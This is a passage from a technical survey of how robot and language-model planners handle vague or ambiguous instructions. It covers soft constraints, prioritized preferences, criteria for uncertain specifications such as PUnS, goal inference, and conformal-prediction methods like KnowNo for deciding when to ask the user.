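The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a scale of exact degrees may be a useful model of a word that has none. Similarly, a straight line or a triangle is a bad model of a circle, but a polygon with many sides is a good one, even though all its sides are straight. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, defends a version of the degree theory called fuzzy plurivaluationism. On this view, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations instead of a single correct assignment of degrees, and people can call a sentence simply true if it is true under all of them.

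A designer can apply the same idea by checking whether a decision stays the same under reasonable changes to the numbers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the banana example gives the same 24 cells whenever the degree at two steps is at least 0.5 and the degree at three steps is below 0.5, so the exact values 0.8 and 0.3 hardly matter. The choice between options A and B is much more sensitive to the numbers. Under the product rule, A loses its lead if its second degree falls from 0.5 to 0.44, and few users could say which of those numbers is right.

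Another reply applies only when the degrees are probabilities. If 0.8 is the share of users who would accept a banana two steps away, a survey can measure it, and it doesn't have to be derived from the meaning of the word. The survey would still leave some uncertainty about any one user.

### Deciding what gives way

Sometimes a planner can't satisfy every condition even if each one is precise. Designers then divide the conditions into hard constraints, which must hold, and soft constraints, which the planner may break at a cost. Version 3 of PDDL introduced a notation for soft constraints, which it calls preferences. For example, a robot may have to put a plate on the table and should preferably also put the fork near the plate, fold the napkin and light a candle:

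```
(:goal (and (on plate table)
            (preference p1 (near fork plate))
            (preference p2 (folded napkin))
            (preference p3 (lit candle))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 3 (is-violated p1))
                     (* 2 (is-violated p2))
                     (* 2 (is-violated p3))))
```

Suppose the robot has time either to place the fork or to do the other two jobs. The penalty is 3 for leaving out the fork and 4 for leaving out the napkin and candle, so the planner leaves out the fork. If the user considers the fork more important than everything else combined, these weights are wrong. Each weight would have to exceed the sum of all the lower ones, as 4, 2 and 1 do. For thirty preferences in strict order, the largest whole-number weight would be more than 500 million. With any such weighting, the planner also makes one total as small as possible, whereas a designer could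 accept a range of expected totals.

Emil Keyder and Hector Geffner showed in 2009 that planners without support for preferences can handle soft goals if they can minimize the cost of actions. At the end of the plan, the planner takes one of two extra actions for each soft goal. The first has zero cost but requires the goal to be true, and the second gives up the goal at a cost equal to the goal's weight. The translation adds only these two actions per soft goal, but finding the lowest-cost plan can still be hard because there are 2ⁿ combinations of n goals to keep or give up.

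*Flexible Graphplan* (Ian Miguel, Peter Jarvis and Qiang Shen, 2000) grades goals and actions on an ordered scale. A plan gets the lowest grade of anything in it. The planner looks for a range of plans, from short ones with serious compromises to longer ones with few or none. For the banana in the corner, it could offer a two-move plan that stops three steps from the apple, a three-move plan that stops two steps away, and a four-move plan that goes right up to it. The user can then decide whether a better position is worth another move. The scale needs only an order, so nobody has to say how much worse one grade is than another. But the planner has to keep searching after it finds the first plan, and because a plan gets its lowest grade, when one low grade is unavoidable the plan's grade doesn't reflect its other compromises.

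### Strict priorities

Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, let a designer write priorities directly. One operator means "A if possible, otherwise B". Another joins two such preferences and makes the first more important. Suppose the fork should go to the left of the plate, or failing that on the napkin, and the cup should go to the right of the plate, or failing that behind it. If the fork takes priority, the four acceptable results have this order:

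| Fork | Cup | Rank | Dissatisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | First choice | 1 | 0.2 |
| First choice | Second choice | 2 | 0.4 |
| Second choice | First choice | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second choice | Second choice | 4 | 0.8 |

A result's score is its rank divided by one more than the number of ranks. Any result that puts the fork or the cup somewhere else scores 1. If each action has a known outcome, the planner chooses the best rank it can reach, and a better result for the cup can never make up for a worse one for the fork.

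When actions have uncertain results, the planner minimizes the expected score, and the priority is no longer strict. A policy that always reaches rank 2 scores 0.4. A policy that reaches rank 1 nine times out of ten and rank 3 otherwise has an expected score of 0.24. The planner chooses the second policy, although it sometimes fails to achieve the first choice for the fork. The equal gaps between scores are also numerical judgments that the user never made.

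Li and colleagues tested the method on an 8 by 8 grid where a robot moved as intended with probability 0.8 and could otherwise slip, sometimes into a hole. The robot was to visit region b if possible, and otherwise a or c. From most starting cells, the method's policy was more likely to reach b than one planned for the plain disjunction "a or b or c", which was more likely to reach a or c. Planning took at most a tenth of a second. However, the automaton for a single temporal formula can be very large, and each operator multiplies the sizes of the automata it joins. Joining ten automata with four stages each could produce more than a million stages.

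### Keeping a rule most of the time

A true-or-false test doesn't distinguish between breaking a rule such as "never enter the office" once and breaking it constantly. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) distinguishes four levels of compliance with rules of the form "always p" in a system that runs forever. The system may never break the rule, break it only finitely many times, both break and keep it infinitely often, or, in the worst case, eventually stop keeping it. The method looks for a strategy that satisfies all the hard constraints however the environment behaves, and satisfies the soft ones as well as possible.

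One example is a robot that guides visitors through a museum. It must visit two exhibitions in order, but it needs a key from the staff office to enter the second. Preferably, it should stay out of the office, the library and a passage that is sometimes occupied. The hard constraints force it to enter the office once, after which it should stay out. To get from one exhibition to the other, it has to use either the library or the passage. By default, the method prefers a robot that alternates between these two routes, and so keeps each rule part of the time, to one that always takes the same route and always breaks the same rule. If the designer reverses the order in which the method compares the levels, it prefers the second robot. As with options A and B, the designer has to decide whether to spread the failures across both rules or concentrate them on one.

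With four levels each, 23 soft constraints have about 70 trillion combinations. To avoid checking them one by one, Dimitrova and colleagues translate the problem for a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all the hard conditions in a logical formula and maximizes the total weight of the soft ones. The solver can still be slow. For the museum, it took less than four seconds to show that no strategy with six internal states could meet the hard constraints. With eight states, it took about 48 minutes and found a strategy that always uses the passage, even when it is occupied. With ten states, it found the better, alternating strategy but reached the two-hour time limit. In a test on power networks with 23 soft constraints, the solver handled four states in under five seconds but ran out of time with six.

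### Asking users for types instead of numbers

All of these methods depend on someone to supply the weights, levels or priorities, and users find this difficult. VeriPlan, a system for checking language models' plans, had a slider for how strictly to enforce each constraint. Users struggled to choose a value and to understand what the slider did. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriPlan's successor, in which users write constraints in ordinary language and label each one hard or soft. A language model translates the hard constraints into temporal logic, and a model checker tests each plan against them. Another language model rates how well the plan meets the soft constraints, from one to five stars.

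Twelve everyday users planned a vacation, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the versions with only hard constraints or no constraints. Their ratings of the full version and the version with only soft constraints did not differ significantly, but they needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full version. The study mostly measured users' experience and did not compare the labels with the old slider, so it is only indirect evidence that labels work better than numbers.

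Five of the twelve users made a soft constraint hard only after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it well enough. Users expected the system to enforce hard constraints without exception, and six were frustrated when it misinterpreted a constraint or missed a violation. One user noticed a five-star plan that broke some of the hard constraints.

Lee and colleagues also tested the system with six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant. The professionals relied mainly on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their rules were precise, such as a budget of $3,500 or a permit that takes a month to arrive, but the system's temporal logic could not express amounts of money or lengths of time.

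## Planning when an instruction has several readings

The probabilities for "near" covered only the distance limit, but some instructions leave the whole goal unclear. "Take care of this email" could be a request for a summary, a draft reply, a sent reply or a tidier inbox, and each reading has its own set of acceptable outcomes. A planner can commit to one reading, or it can assign probabilities to several and look for a plan that does well across them.

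### Giving each reading a probability

Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, describe a program that decides which tools a language-model agent may use at each step. To do this, the program needs a goal in a fixed vocabulary. For the email, it lists candidates such as email_summarized, draft_created, email_sent and email_archived, each with a confidence score. In the simplest version, it accepts the top candidate only if that candidate's score p₁ is high enough and far enough above the runner-up's score p₂:

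p₁ ≥ τ and p₁ − p₂ ≥ m.

Otherwise the agent has to ask the user. For example, if τ is 0.5 and m is 0.2, scores of 0.5 and 0.45 lead to a question because the top candidate is ahead by only 0.05. The program can also require a question if the request lacks a detail, contains a vague verb such as "handle", or would lead to an action such as sending or deleting.

Babu and Shukla tested seven language models on 120 tasks with simulated tools. The table shows how often the agent achieved a goal that the user did not intend. One of the two simpler methods always accepts the top candidate, and the other picks the one whose description is most similar to the request.

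| Kind of request | Tasks | Top candidate | Most similar description | GIST-CMTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | 40 | 8.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Several possible goals | 40 | 46.8% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Missing detail | 30 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Question required | 10 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, GIST-CMTF completed 97.0% of tasks, compared with 80.1% for the method that always accepts the top candidate. Nearly all of the gain came from requests with several possible goals, where the agent asked a question in 97.5% of runs. It also asked needlessly in 16.8% of runs with a clear goal. These results don't show how much the confidence scores contributed, because the test requests with several possible goals use verbs like "handle" and "take care of", which the program can treat as signs of ambiguity regardless of the scores.

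Scores from a language model need not add up to 1. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) turns an ambiguous instruction into several temporal-logic formulas with plausibility scores, and divides each score by the total:

pⱼ = sⱼ / (s₁ + … + sₘ).

If three readings of an instruction have scores of 6, 3 and 1, dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 1 but may not be accurate. They are accurate only if readings with a probability of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time, and checking this requires many instructions whose meaning is known.

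### Four criteria for an uncertain specification

A run, meaning a sequence of actions and its results, either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but there is no obvious definition of satisfying ten formulas that are each only probably right. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) proposes four definitions. Each reading is a formula in temporal logic, so it can restrict the order of events as well as the result. Let s(r, φ) be 1 if run r satisfies reading φ and −1 if it doesn't, and let P(φ) be the probability of φ. Each definition gives run r a score J(r), and the planner looks for the run with the highest score, or the highest expected score if actions have uncertain results.

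| Criterion | Score J(r) |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(r, φ*), where φ* is the reading with the highest probability |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(r, φ) over all readings |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) · s(r, φ) over all readings |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) · s(r, φ) over the readings in K |

To form K, the designer chooses a risk level δ and adds readings from most to least likely until their total probability is at least 1 − δ.

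The name of the PUnS "minimum regret" criterion is misleading. In decision theory, regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible given the facts. The better-known minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible gap is smallest, and it ignores probabilities. The PUnS criterion is instead an average weighted by probability. If a run satisfies the right reading with probability p, its score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the best run is the one most likely to satisfy that reading.

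The two rules can give different results. Suppose "to the left of the teapot" means the speaker's left with probability 0.9 and the robot's left with probability 0.1. Under minimum regret, the robot puts the cup on the speaker's left. Under minimax regret, the two sides tie because either one could be completely wrong.

Shah and colleagues compare the criteria in a small world with a starting point and four corners. The same corner is forbidden under every reading, and the other three are A, B and C. In one of their cases, the correct reading requires a visit to A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.25 or C with probability 0.35, and no reading forbids visiting the other two as well. The table gives the scores of three possible runs.

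| Corners visited | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Maximum coverage and minimum regret both send the robot to all three corners. Under the most likely criterion, the robot only has to visit A. With a risk level of 0.3, the readings in K need a total probability of at least 0.7. The readings for A and C total 0.75, so the planner drops the reading that requires B. Robots that Shah and colleagues trained with each criterion behaved this way.

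In another case, the readings conflict. One reading requires a visit to A and forbids corner C, with probability 0.05. Another requires a visit to B and also forbids C, with probability 0.15. The third requires a visit to C, with probability 0.8. Visiting A and B satisfies two of the three readings, so its maximum coverage score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Visiting C scores −1, so the robot visits A and B under maximum coverage, although that run is acceptable with a probability of only 0.2. Under minimum regret, visiting A and B scores 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.6 and visiting C scores 0.6, so the robot goes to C.

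Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when formulas come from different experts and the aim is to satisfy as many of them as possible. Maximum coverage is a poor choice for one user's instruction because the result depends on how the list divides up the possible readings. If a language model lists the same reading twice in different words, it is counted twice. Minimum regret is unaffected as long as the two versions split that reading's probability.

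The conflicting case also shows a weakness in the chance-constrained criterion. With a risk level of 0.1, K contains the readings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15, which no run can satisfy together. The planner goes to C and fails with probability 0.2, twice the stated risk. The risk level limits the probability of the readings that the planner ignores. It limits the chance of failure only if a run can satisfy all the remaining readings.

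### Satisfying every reading or any reading

If one run satisfies every reading on the list, the planner doesn't have to identify the right one. It aims for the outcomes that all the readings allow. Precision is then 1 as long as the right reading is on the list, but coverage may be low.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the opposite rule. A language model predicts several goals that would each satisfy the instruction, and a plan succeeds if any one of them holds at the end. A disjunction like this suits alternatives that the user would accept equally, but not rival readings of the instruction. In the world with four corners, visiting only B would satisfy the rule, although it has only a 0.25 probability of being acceptable.

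Satisfying every reading can also go wrong if the candidate goals don't state what each reading forbids. Each candidate goal for the email specifies only one condition that must be true at the end, so an agent could satisfy all of them by summarizing the email, drafting a reply, sending it and archiving the conversation. This run gets the best possible score under maximum coverage and minimum regret, but it would dismay a user who wanted only a summary. If the summary goal were "summarize the email and send nothing", it would conflict with email_sent, and the planner would have to weigh the two against each other.

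### One decision process for all the readings

To apply these criteria, a planner must track the robot's progress under every reading. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, give a small example with two readings, involving a fork, a plate and a bowl. Both readings require the robot never to place the fork and eventually to place the bowl. The stricter reading, which has probability 0.3, also requires the plate to be on the table before the bowl. The other has probability 0.7 and no requirement for the plate.

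Each formula becomes an automaton whose stages record what the robot still has to do. The stricter reading has four stages and the looser one has three, so there are 12 pairs of stages. Only five of them can occur:

| What has happened | Stricter reading | Looser reading | Minimum regret score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
| Plate placed | Undecided, plate done | Undecided | None yet |
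| Plate placed, then bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 |
| Bowl placed without the plate | Broken | Satisfied | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork placed before the bowl | Broken | Broken | −1 |

The other seven pairs are impossible. For example, no run can satisfy the stricter reading and break the looser one. The program finds the possible pairs by starting from the initial pair and following every event that could come next.

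It then combines these pairs with the states of the table into a single Markov decision process, in which the robot receives its score when every reading has been decided. Shah and colleagues prove that such a process exists for every PUnS problem, so a designer can use any standard method for learning or planning in Markov decision processes. The process also handles obstacles better than a plain conjunction of the readings. If the cupboard contains no plates, the robot cannot satisfy the conjunction, but it can still place the bowl and score 0.4.

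The main drawback is the size of the process. If n readings have k stages each, there can be up to kⁿ combinations, or about 10¹⁵ for 25 readings with four stages each. The number is usually far smaller because readings of the same task overlap and rule out most combinations, as they did for the plate and bowl. This reduction isn't guaranteed when the readings are unrelated.

### The dinner-table experiment

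Shah and colleagues tested PUnS on a robot arm that sets a table with eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the robot has to place them in that order. The other five pieces can go down at any time. This leaves 8!/3! = 6,720 valid orders.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that infers possible readings of a task from demonstrations rather than language. Each reading is a formula made by conjoining three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks that must occur in a certain order. The program begins with a probability for each combination of clauses and updates it after each demonstration. It favors restrictive formulas. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas and one of them has an extra clause,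 it counts twice as strongly for the formula with the extra clause.

A demonstration is unlikely to satisfy many clauses by accident, but a repeated coincidence can look like a rule. If a teacher happens to put the spoon down before the fork ten times in a row, the evidence favors a formula that requires this order over one that doesn't by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. In simulations, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah found that learning from demonstrations alone could produce a confident belief in the wrong formula, and they suggest that repeated identical demonstrations may be the cause.

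For the dinner table, Shah, Li and Shah chose the distribution learned from 30 demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. The automaton for all 25 had 3,025 stages. Combined with the 256 possible states of the table, these gave a decision process with 774,400 states.

The robot learned by trial and error in a simulation, where each attempt to place a piece succeeded with probability 0.8. The formulas don't affect whether an attempt succeeds, so the program could use each attempt to update its estimates for all 3,025 stages at once. This made learning faster and more consistent. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion. The experiment did not include maximum coverage.

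| Criterion | Formulas used | Stages | Distinct orders | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot broke that rule in about half of its runs, as one would expect if it ignored the order of two pieces in the stack. Such a formula would allow 13,440 orders, including all 6,720 valid ones, so its coverage would be 1 and its precision 1/2. On the real arm, the robot trained with the most-likely-formula criterion made a mistake in 8 of 20 runs, while those trained with the other criteria made none.

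Minimum regret was the safest but least flexible. Under it, the robot used at most 29% of the valid orders, compared with up to 63% and 73% for the two chance-constrained versions. If the robot had chosen among all the valid orders at random, 20,000 runs would have included about 6,400 different ones. Some of the 25 formulas presumably contained ordering rules that the demonstrations followed only by chance, and the robot obeyed those too.

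For this task, a risk level of 0.1 looks like the best compromise. It needed about a seventh as many stages as minimum regret and used more than twice as many orders. The difference between 3 and 5 violations could easily be chance. But a designer would not know this in advance, because counting violations requires the true formula.

### Adding evidence from the user's actions

The words of an instruction may leave its possible readings about equally likely. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) also use the user's actions as evidence in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. In their main test, a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and a robot can help by fetching keys or opening doors. If the person asks for "the red key" when there are several, their movements may show which gem they are heading for, and so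 which key they mean.

The system, called CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal g and a joint plan π for both of them. In simplified form, it combines the person's words u and actions a according to Bayes' rule:

P(g, π | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(π | g) · P(u | π) · P(a | π).

A language model estimates P(u | π), the chance that someone with this plan would use these words. A planner supplies P(a | π), assuming that people usually choose efficient actions. The formula leaves out the robot's own actions because a robot that had been standing still might otherwise treat its inaction as evidence that the person didn't need help.

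Across 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the instruction gave it 0.55, and one that used only the actions gave it 0.31, not much better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. Some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal, so a perfect score was impossible.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two, and only one leads to both of the gems the person might want. CLIPS unlocks that one. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either gem, and this door gives a 12-step route to both. The other door gives a 10-step route to one gem, but the person needs 20 steps if they want the other. The steps needed then average 12 with the first door and 15 with the second. Under minimum regret, the doors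 would be equally good, since the person gets the gem either way.

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is practical for four gems or a dozen household tasks, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this breaks down when there are many goals, plans and commands. CLIPS also works with goals about the final state, whereas PUnS can handle rules about order. The weighted formulas in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation* are closer to the input PUnS needs, but that paper instead proposes showing users the movements each formula would produce, so they can choose the one they meant.

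### When the right reading is missing

These calculations all assume that the right reading is on the list. The probabilities of the listed readings add up to 1, which implies there is no chance that all of them are wrong. Suppose that chance is actually 30% in the world with four corners. A run that visits A, B and C still gets a perfect minimum regret score of 1, although the chance that it is acceptable may be as low as 70%. The two readings that the planner keeps at a risk level of 0.3 have a calculated combined probability of 0.75, but the actual figure is only 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53.

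More evidence doesn't necessarily help. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that these methods use human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues give the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from her. If distance from people is not among the robot's possible objectives, the robot takes the push as support for some other objective and learns something she didn't intend. Bobu and colleagues propose estimating how relevant each correction is to the robot's possible objectives and learning less from corrections that fit none of them. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

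Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, measured how much a ranking of candidate goals depends on which candidates are listed. Their method asks a language model to compare the candidates two at a time and ranks them by their wins and losses. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the method was always right when the list was guaranteed to include the correct answer. When the model generated the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%, about the same as for simpler methods. The test doesn't show how many errors occurred because the list lacked the answer and how many because the method ranked it too low, and quiz questions are only a rough substitute for instructions.

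A language model may do better in a familiar domain. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes after hearing a preference such as "I want something sweet and healthy". Without asking questions, the robot took an average of 1.92 unnecessary steps per meal when it had the list of recipes and 4.90 when it had to come up with possible dishes itself. But its top three guesses included the right dish 98% of the time without the list and 89% with it, so failing to think of the right dish is unlikely to explain most of the extra steps.

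Leaving out a reading also does less harm if the others are close to it. At a risk level of 0.3, the dinner-table planner used only the three most likely formulas, which did not include the true one. It still broke the true rules in just 13 of 20,000 runs, presumably because the three formulas together contained the ordering rules that mattered. Candidates are often this close when they all come from the same template, but readings such as "summarize the email" and "delete the email" have much less in common.

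A planner can revise the list as it learns more instead of fixing it in advance. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, treat the set of goal states as something the robot has to discover. Their robot is told to find "the barrel with the hazardous content" without knowing where the barrels are or what will identify the right one. Because an exact probability distribution over all the possible goals and surroundings would be intractable, their system, CLUE, has a language model keep a written record of what the robot has confirmed, what it suspects, what it has ruled out and what remains uncertain. The model rewrites the record after each observation. In one run, the robot pulled tarps off two barrels and read the signs underneath to find the hazardous one.

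On 15 tasks with a real four-legged robot, CLUE's success rate was within 7 percentage points of an oracle policy's and more than four times that of a language-model planner without feedback. CLUE can add a reading that nobody listed at the start. But the record contains no probabilities, so a planner can't use it to calculate a minimum regret score or to keep the risk of failure below a chosen level.

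## Narrowing the readings by asking or offering options

A robot can use the four criteria for uncertain specifications to choose a plan given its current set of readings. If a user is nearby, the robot can also reduce the number of readings by asking which one is right or by offering several plans for the user to choose from. Both take up the user's time, so the designer has to decide when an answer is worth the interruption.

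### Prediction sets

With GIST-CMTF, someone has to choose the thresholds for when the agent asks a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, which calculates its threshold from past tasks so that the robot succeeds at a rate the user has chosen. For example, the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

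1. A language model writes four different next steps, labeled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program asks the model which option is right and reads off the probability of each letter. Scoring single letters avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
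4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose from the set. A user who chooses E supplies the missing action.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of calibration tasks with known answers. For each task, the program calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. With N tasks and an acceptable error level ε, it multiplies N + 1 by 1 − ε, rounds up to a whole number k, and finds the kth smallest score, q. The cut-off is 1 − q.

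With 99 calibration tasks and an error level of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error score is 0.7, options with a probability of at least 0.3 stay. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.2 to E. Both bowls stay, so the robot asks which one the user means. If the probabilities were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl would stay and the robot would act without asking. If all five options had a probability of 0.2, none would stay, so the robot would call the user but have nothing to offer, and the user would have to stop the task.

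The method works because a new task of the same kind adds a 100th error score, which is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no higher than 0.7, so the right option has a probability of at least 0.3 and stays in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces high error scores and therefore a low probability cut-off, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

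A simpler method fills the set as the chance-constrained criterion does, until the total probability reaches 90%. In the first example it would keep all three, because the probabilities of the two bowls add up to only 0.8. This method does depend on accurate probabilities.

### What the guarantee assumes

Statisticians call the 90% figure a coverage guarantee. Coverage here means whether a prediction set contains the right option, not how much of the intended set a specification admits. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so calibrating a robot in an office kitchen gives no guarantee for a nursery. For it to guarantee success as well, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, and the user must answer correctly.

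Even then, the guarantee holds on average over tasks, not for each instruction. If one instruction in ten is vague, a robot that gets every clear instruction right and every vague one wrong still reaches 90%. A user who mostly gives vague instructions would get little from that guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. The actual rate for any one set of 99 tasks varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues use 400 tasks, which halves the variation, and a stricter cut-off, so that their calibration set has a 99% chance of achieving the target rate. Labeling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks.

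Tasks with several steps need a further change. If the set included the right option 90% of the time at each of five independent steps, it would include it at all five in only 59% of tasks. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, and uses the resulting cut-off at every step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

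When several options are acceptable, the set only has to contain one of them. But if a user wants a soda and would accept Coke or Sprite, and both stay in the set, the robot still asks, because it counts the options without checking whether the user cares about the difference. Users therefore have to answer some questions about details they didn't need to specify.

KnowNo's error level also treats bringing the wrong soda and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as equally bad. A designer could instead weigh how bad each error is against the burden of asking. If an error is c times as bad for the user as a question, and the best option is right with probability p, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) · c > 1. At p = 0.45, an error only has to be about twice as bad as a question. At p = 0.95, it has to be more than 20 times as bad, which is true of a fire in the microwave but probably not of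 the wrong soda. Unlike conformal prediction, though, this rule needs accurate probabilities.

### How often KnowNo asks

The main experiments used PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls by following instructions that left a description ("receptacle" for a bowl), number ("a few blocks") or position ("next to the green bowl") unclear. Each type had 200 trials, and KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. For unclear positions, it needed up to 24% less help than the simpler method at the same success rate.

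Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. One sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, and the other moved objects in an office kitchen. They adjusted the simpler method so that it planned as accurately as KnowNo.

| Task | Method | Completed | Average options kept | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never asks | 38% | – | 0% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
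| Sorting food | KnowNo | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 51% | – | 0% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |

In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks, above its target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% because it sometimes failed to carry the plan out. The user answered about 2.7 questions for each failure avoided. That seems reasonable in a kitchen with a microwave, where a mistake can cause damage, but these tests contained many ambiguities by design. In the sorting task, the robot needed help at least once in 92% of trials, so the user would have had to stay available in nearly all of them.

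A weaker language model leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 favored options D and E regardless of their content. In the kitchen tasks, it still met the 85% target for correct plans, but it needed help in 86% of those tasks.

A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), treats KnowNo as a basic baseline. It uses Bayesian inference and an estimate of each action's feasibility to bring the model's confidence closer to the robot's real chance of success. The robot could then drop infeasible options from the set without asking a question.

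### Answers in the conversation

Sometimes the user has already supplied the missing detail. If the conversation was about a potato, "put the heated one on the table" needs no question. Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, tested whether robot planners can use such clues. Their benchmark has 2,700 household instructions, each preceded by a conversation, at nine levels of difficulty. The levels combine three ways of referring to objects with three kinds of conversation:

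- **References:** The instruction names the object, or it uses a phrase such as "the heated one" while the conversation names the object freely, or the conversation too names it only once.
- **Conversations:** The conversation is complete, or it contains a distracting name (such as a Mrs. Rose in a house with a rose), or it has the distraction and also lacks some of the clues.

The benchmark's term for all of this is vagueness, but "the heated one" is underspecified, and the conversation supplies the missing information. Across the planners tested, indirect references lowered success rates by 7.4% to 36.9%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B with SayCan, a well-known planning method, when the conversation was complete. For the results in the last column, the model rewrote the instruction in clear terms before planning.

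| Object named in | Success | Failed to identify the object | Other failures | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and conversation | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% | 59.0% |
| Conversation only | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Conversation, once | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% | 29.3% |

Nearly all of the added failures came from missing the right object. Removing the conversation raised success from 46.9% to 57.7% when the instruction named the object, but cut it from 30.1% to 13.1% when only the conversation did. Rewriting the instruction keeps the useful clue, drops the rest of the conversation, and requires nothing more from the user, but most of the loss in success remained.

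Jiang, Zhou and Yang concentrated on small models from 2024 because many robots can't run large ones on board. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how the best current models perform. They also built the benchmark from short, single-objective tasks that Llama 3.1-8B with SayCan could complete when given clear instructions.

### Ask the user or check the world

An agent can find other missing facts itself. A customer who wants a "later" flight has to say how much later, but an airline's agent can look up the ticket number. *Clarify the User or Verify the World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test in which language-model agents serve the customers of shops and airlines. In 89.1% of these events, the missing information concerned the world, such as the state of a booking or a company rule, and in the other 10.9% it was something the customer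 had to supply. These proportions may well differ in a home, where a robot has no database of the family's belongings.

Their system, ProUR, has a language model guess five interpretations of the customer's goal. For each interpretation k, it estimates a probability distribution pₖ over the agent's next action. The entropy H of a distribution measures how spread out it is, and is 0 if one action is certain. ProUR takes the average distribution p̄ and splits its entropy into two parts:

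H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ).

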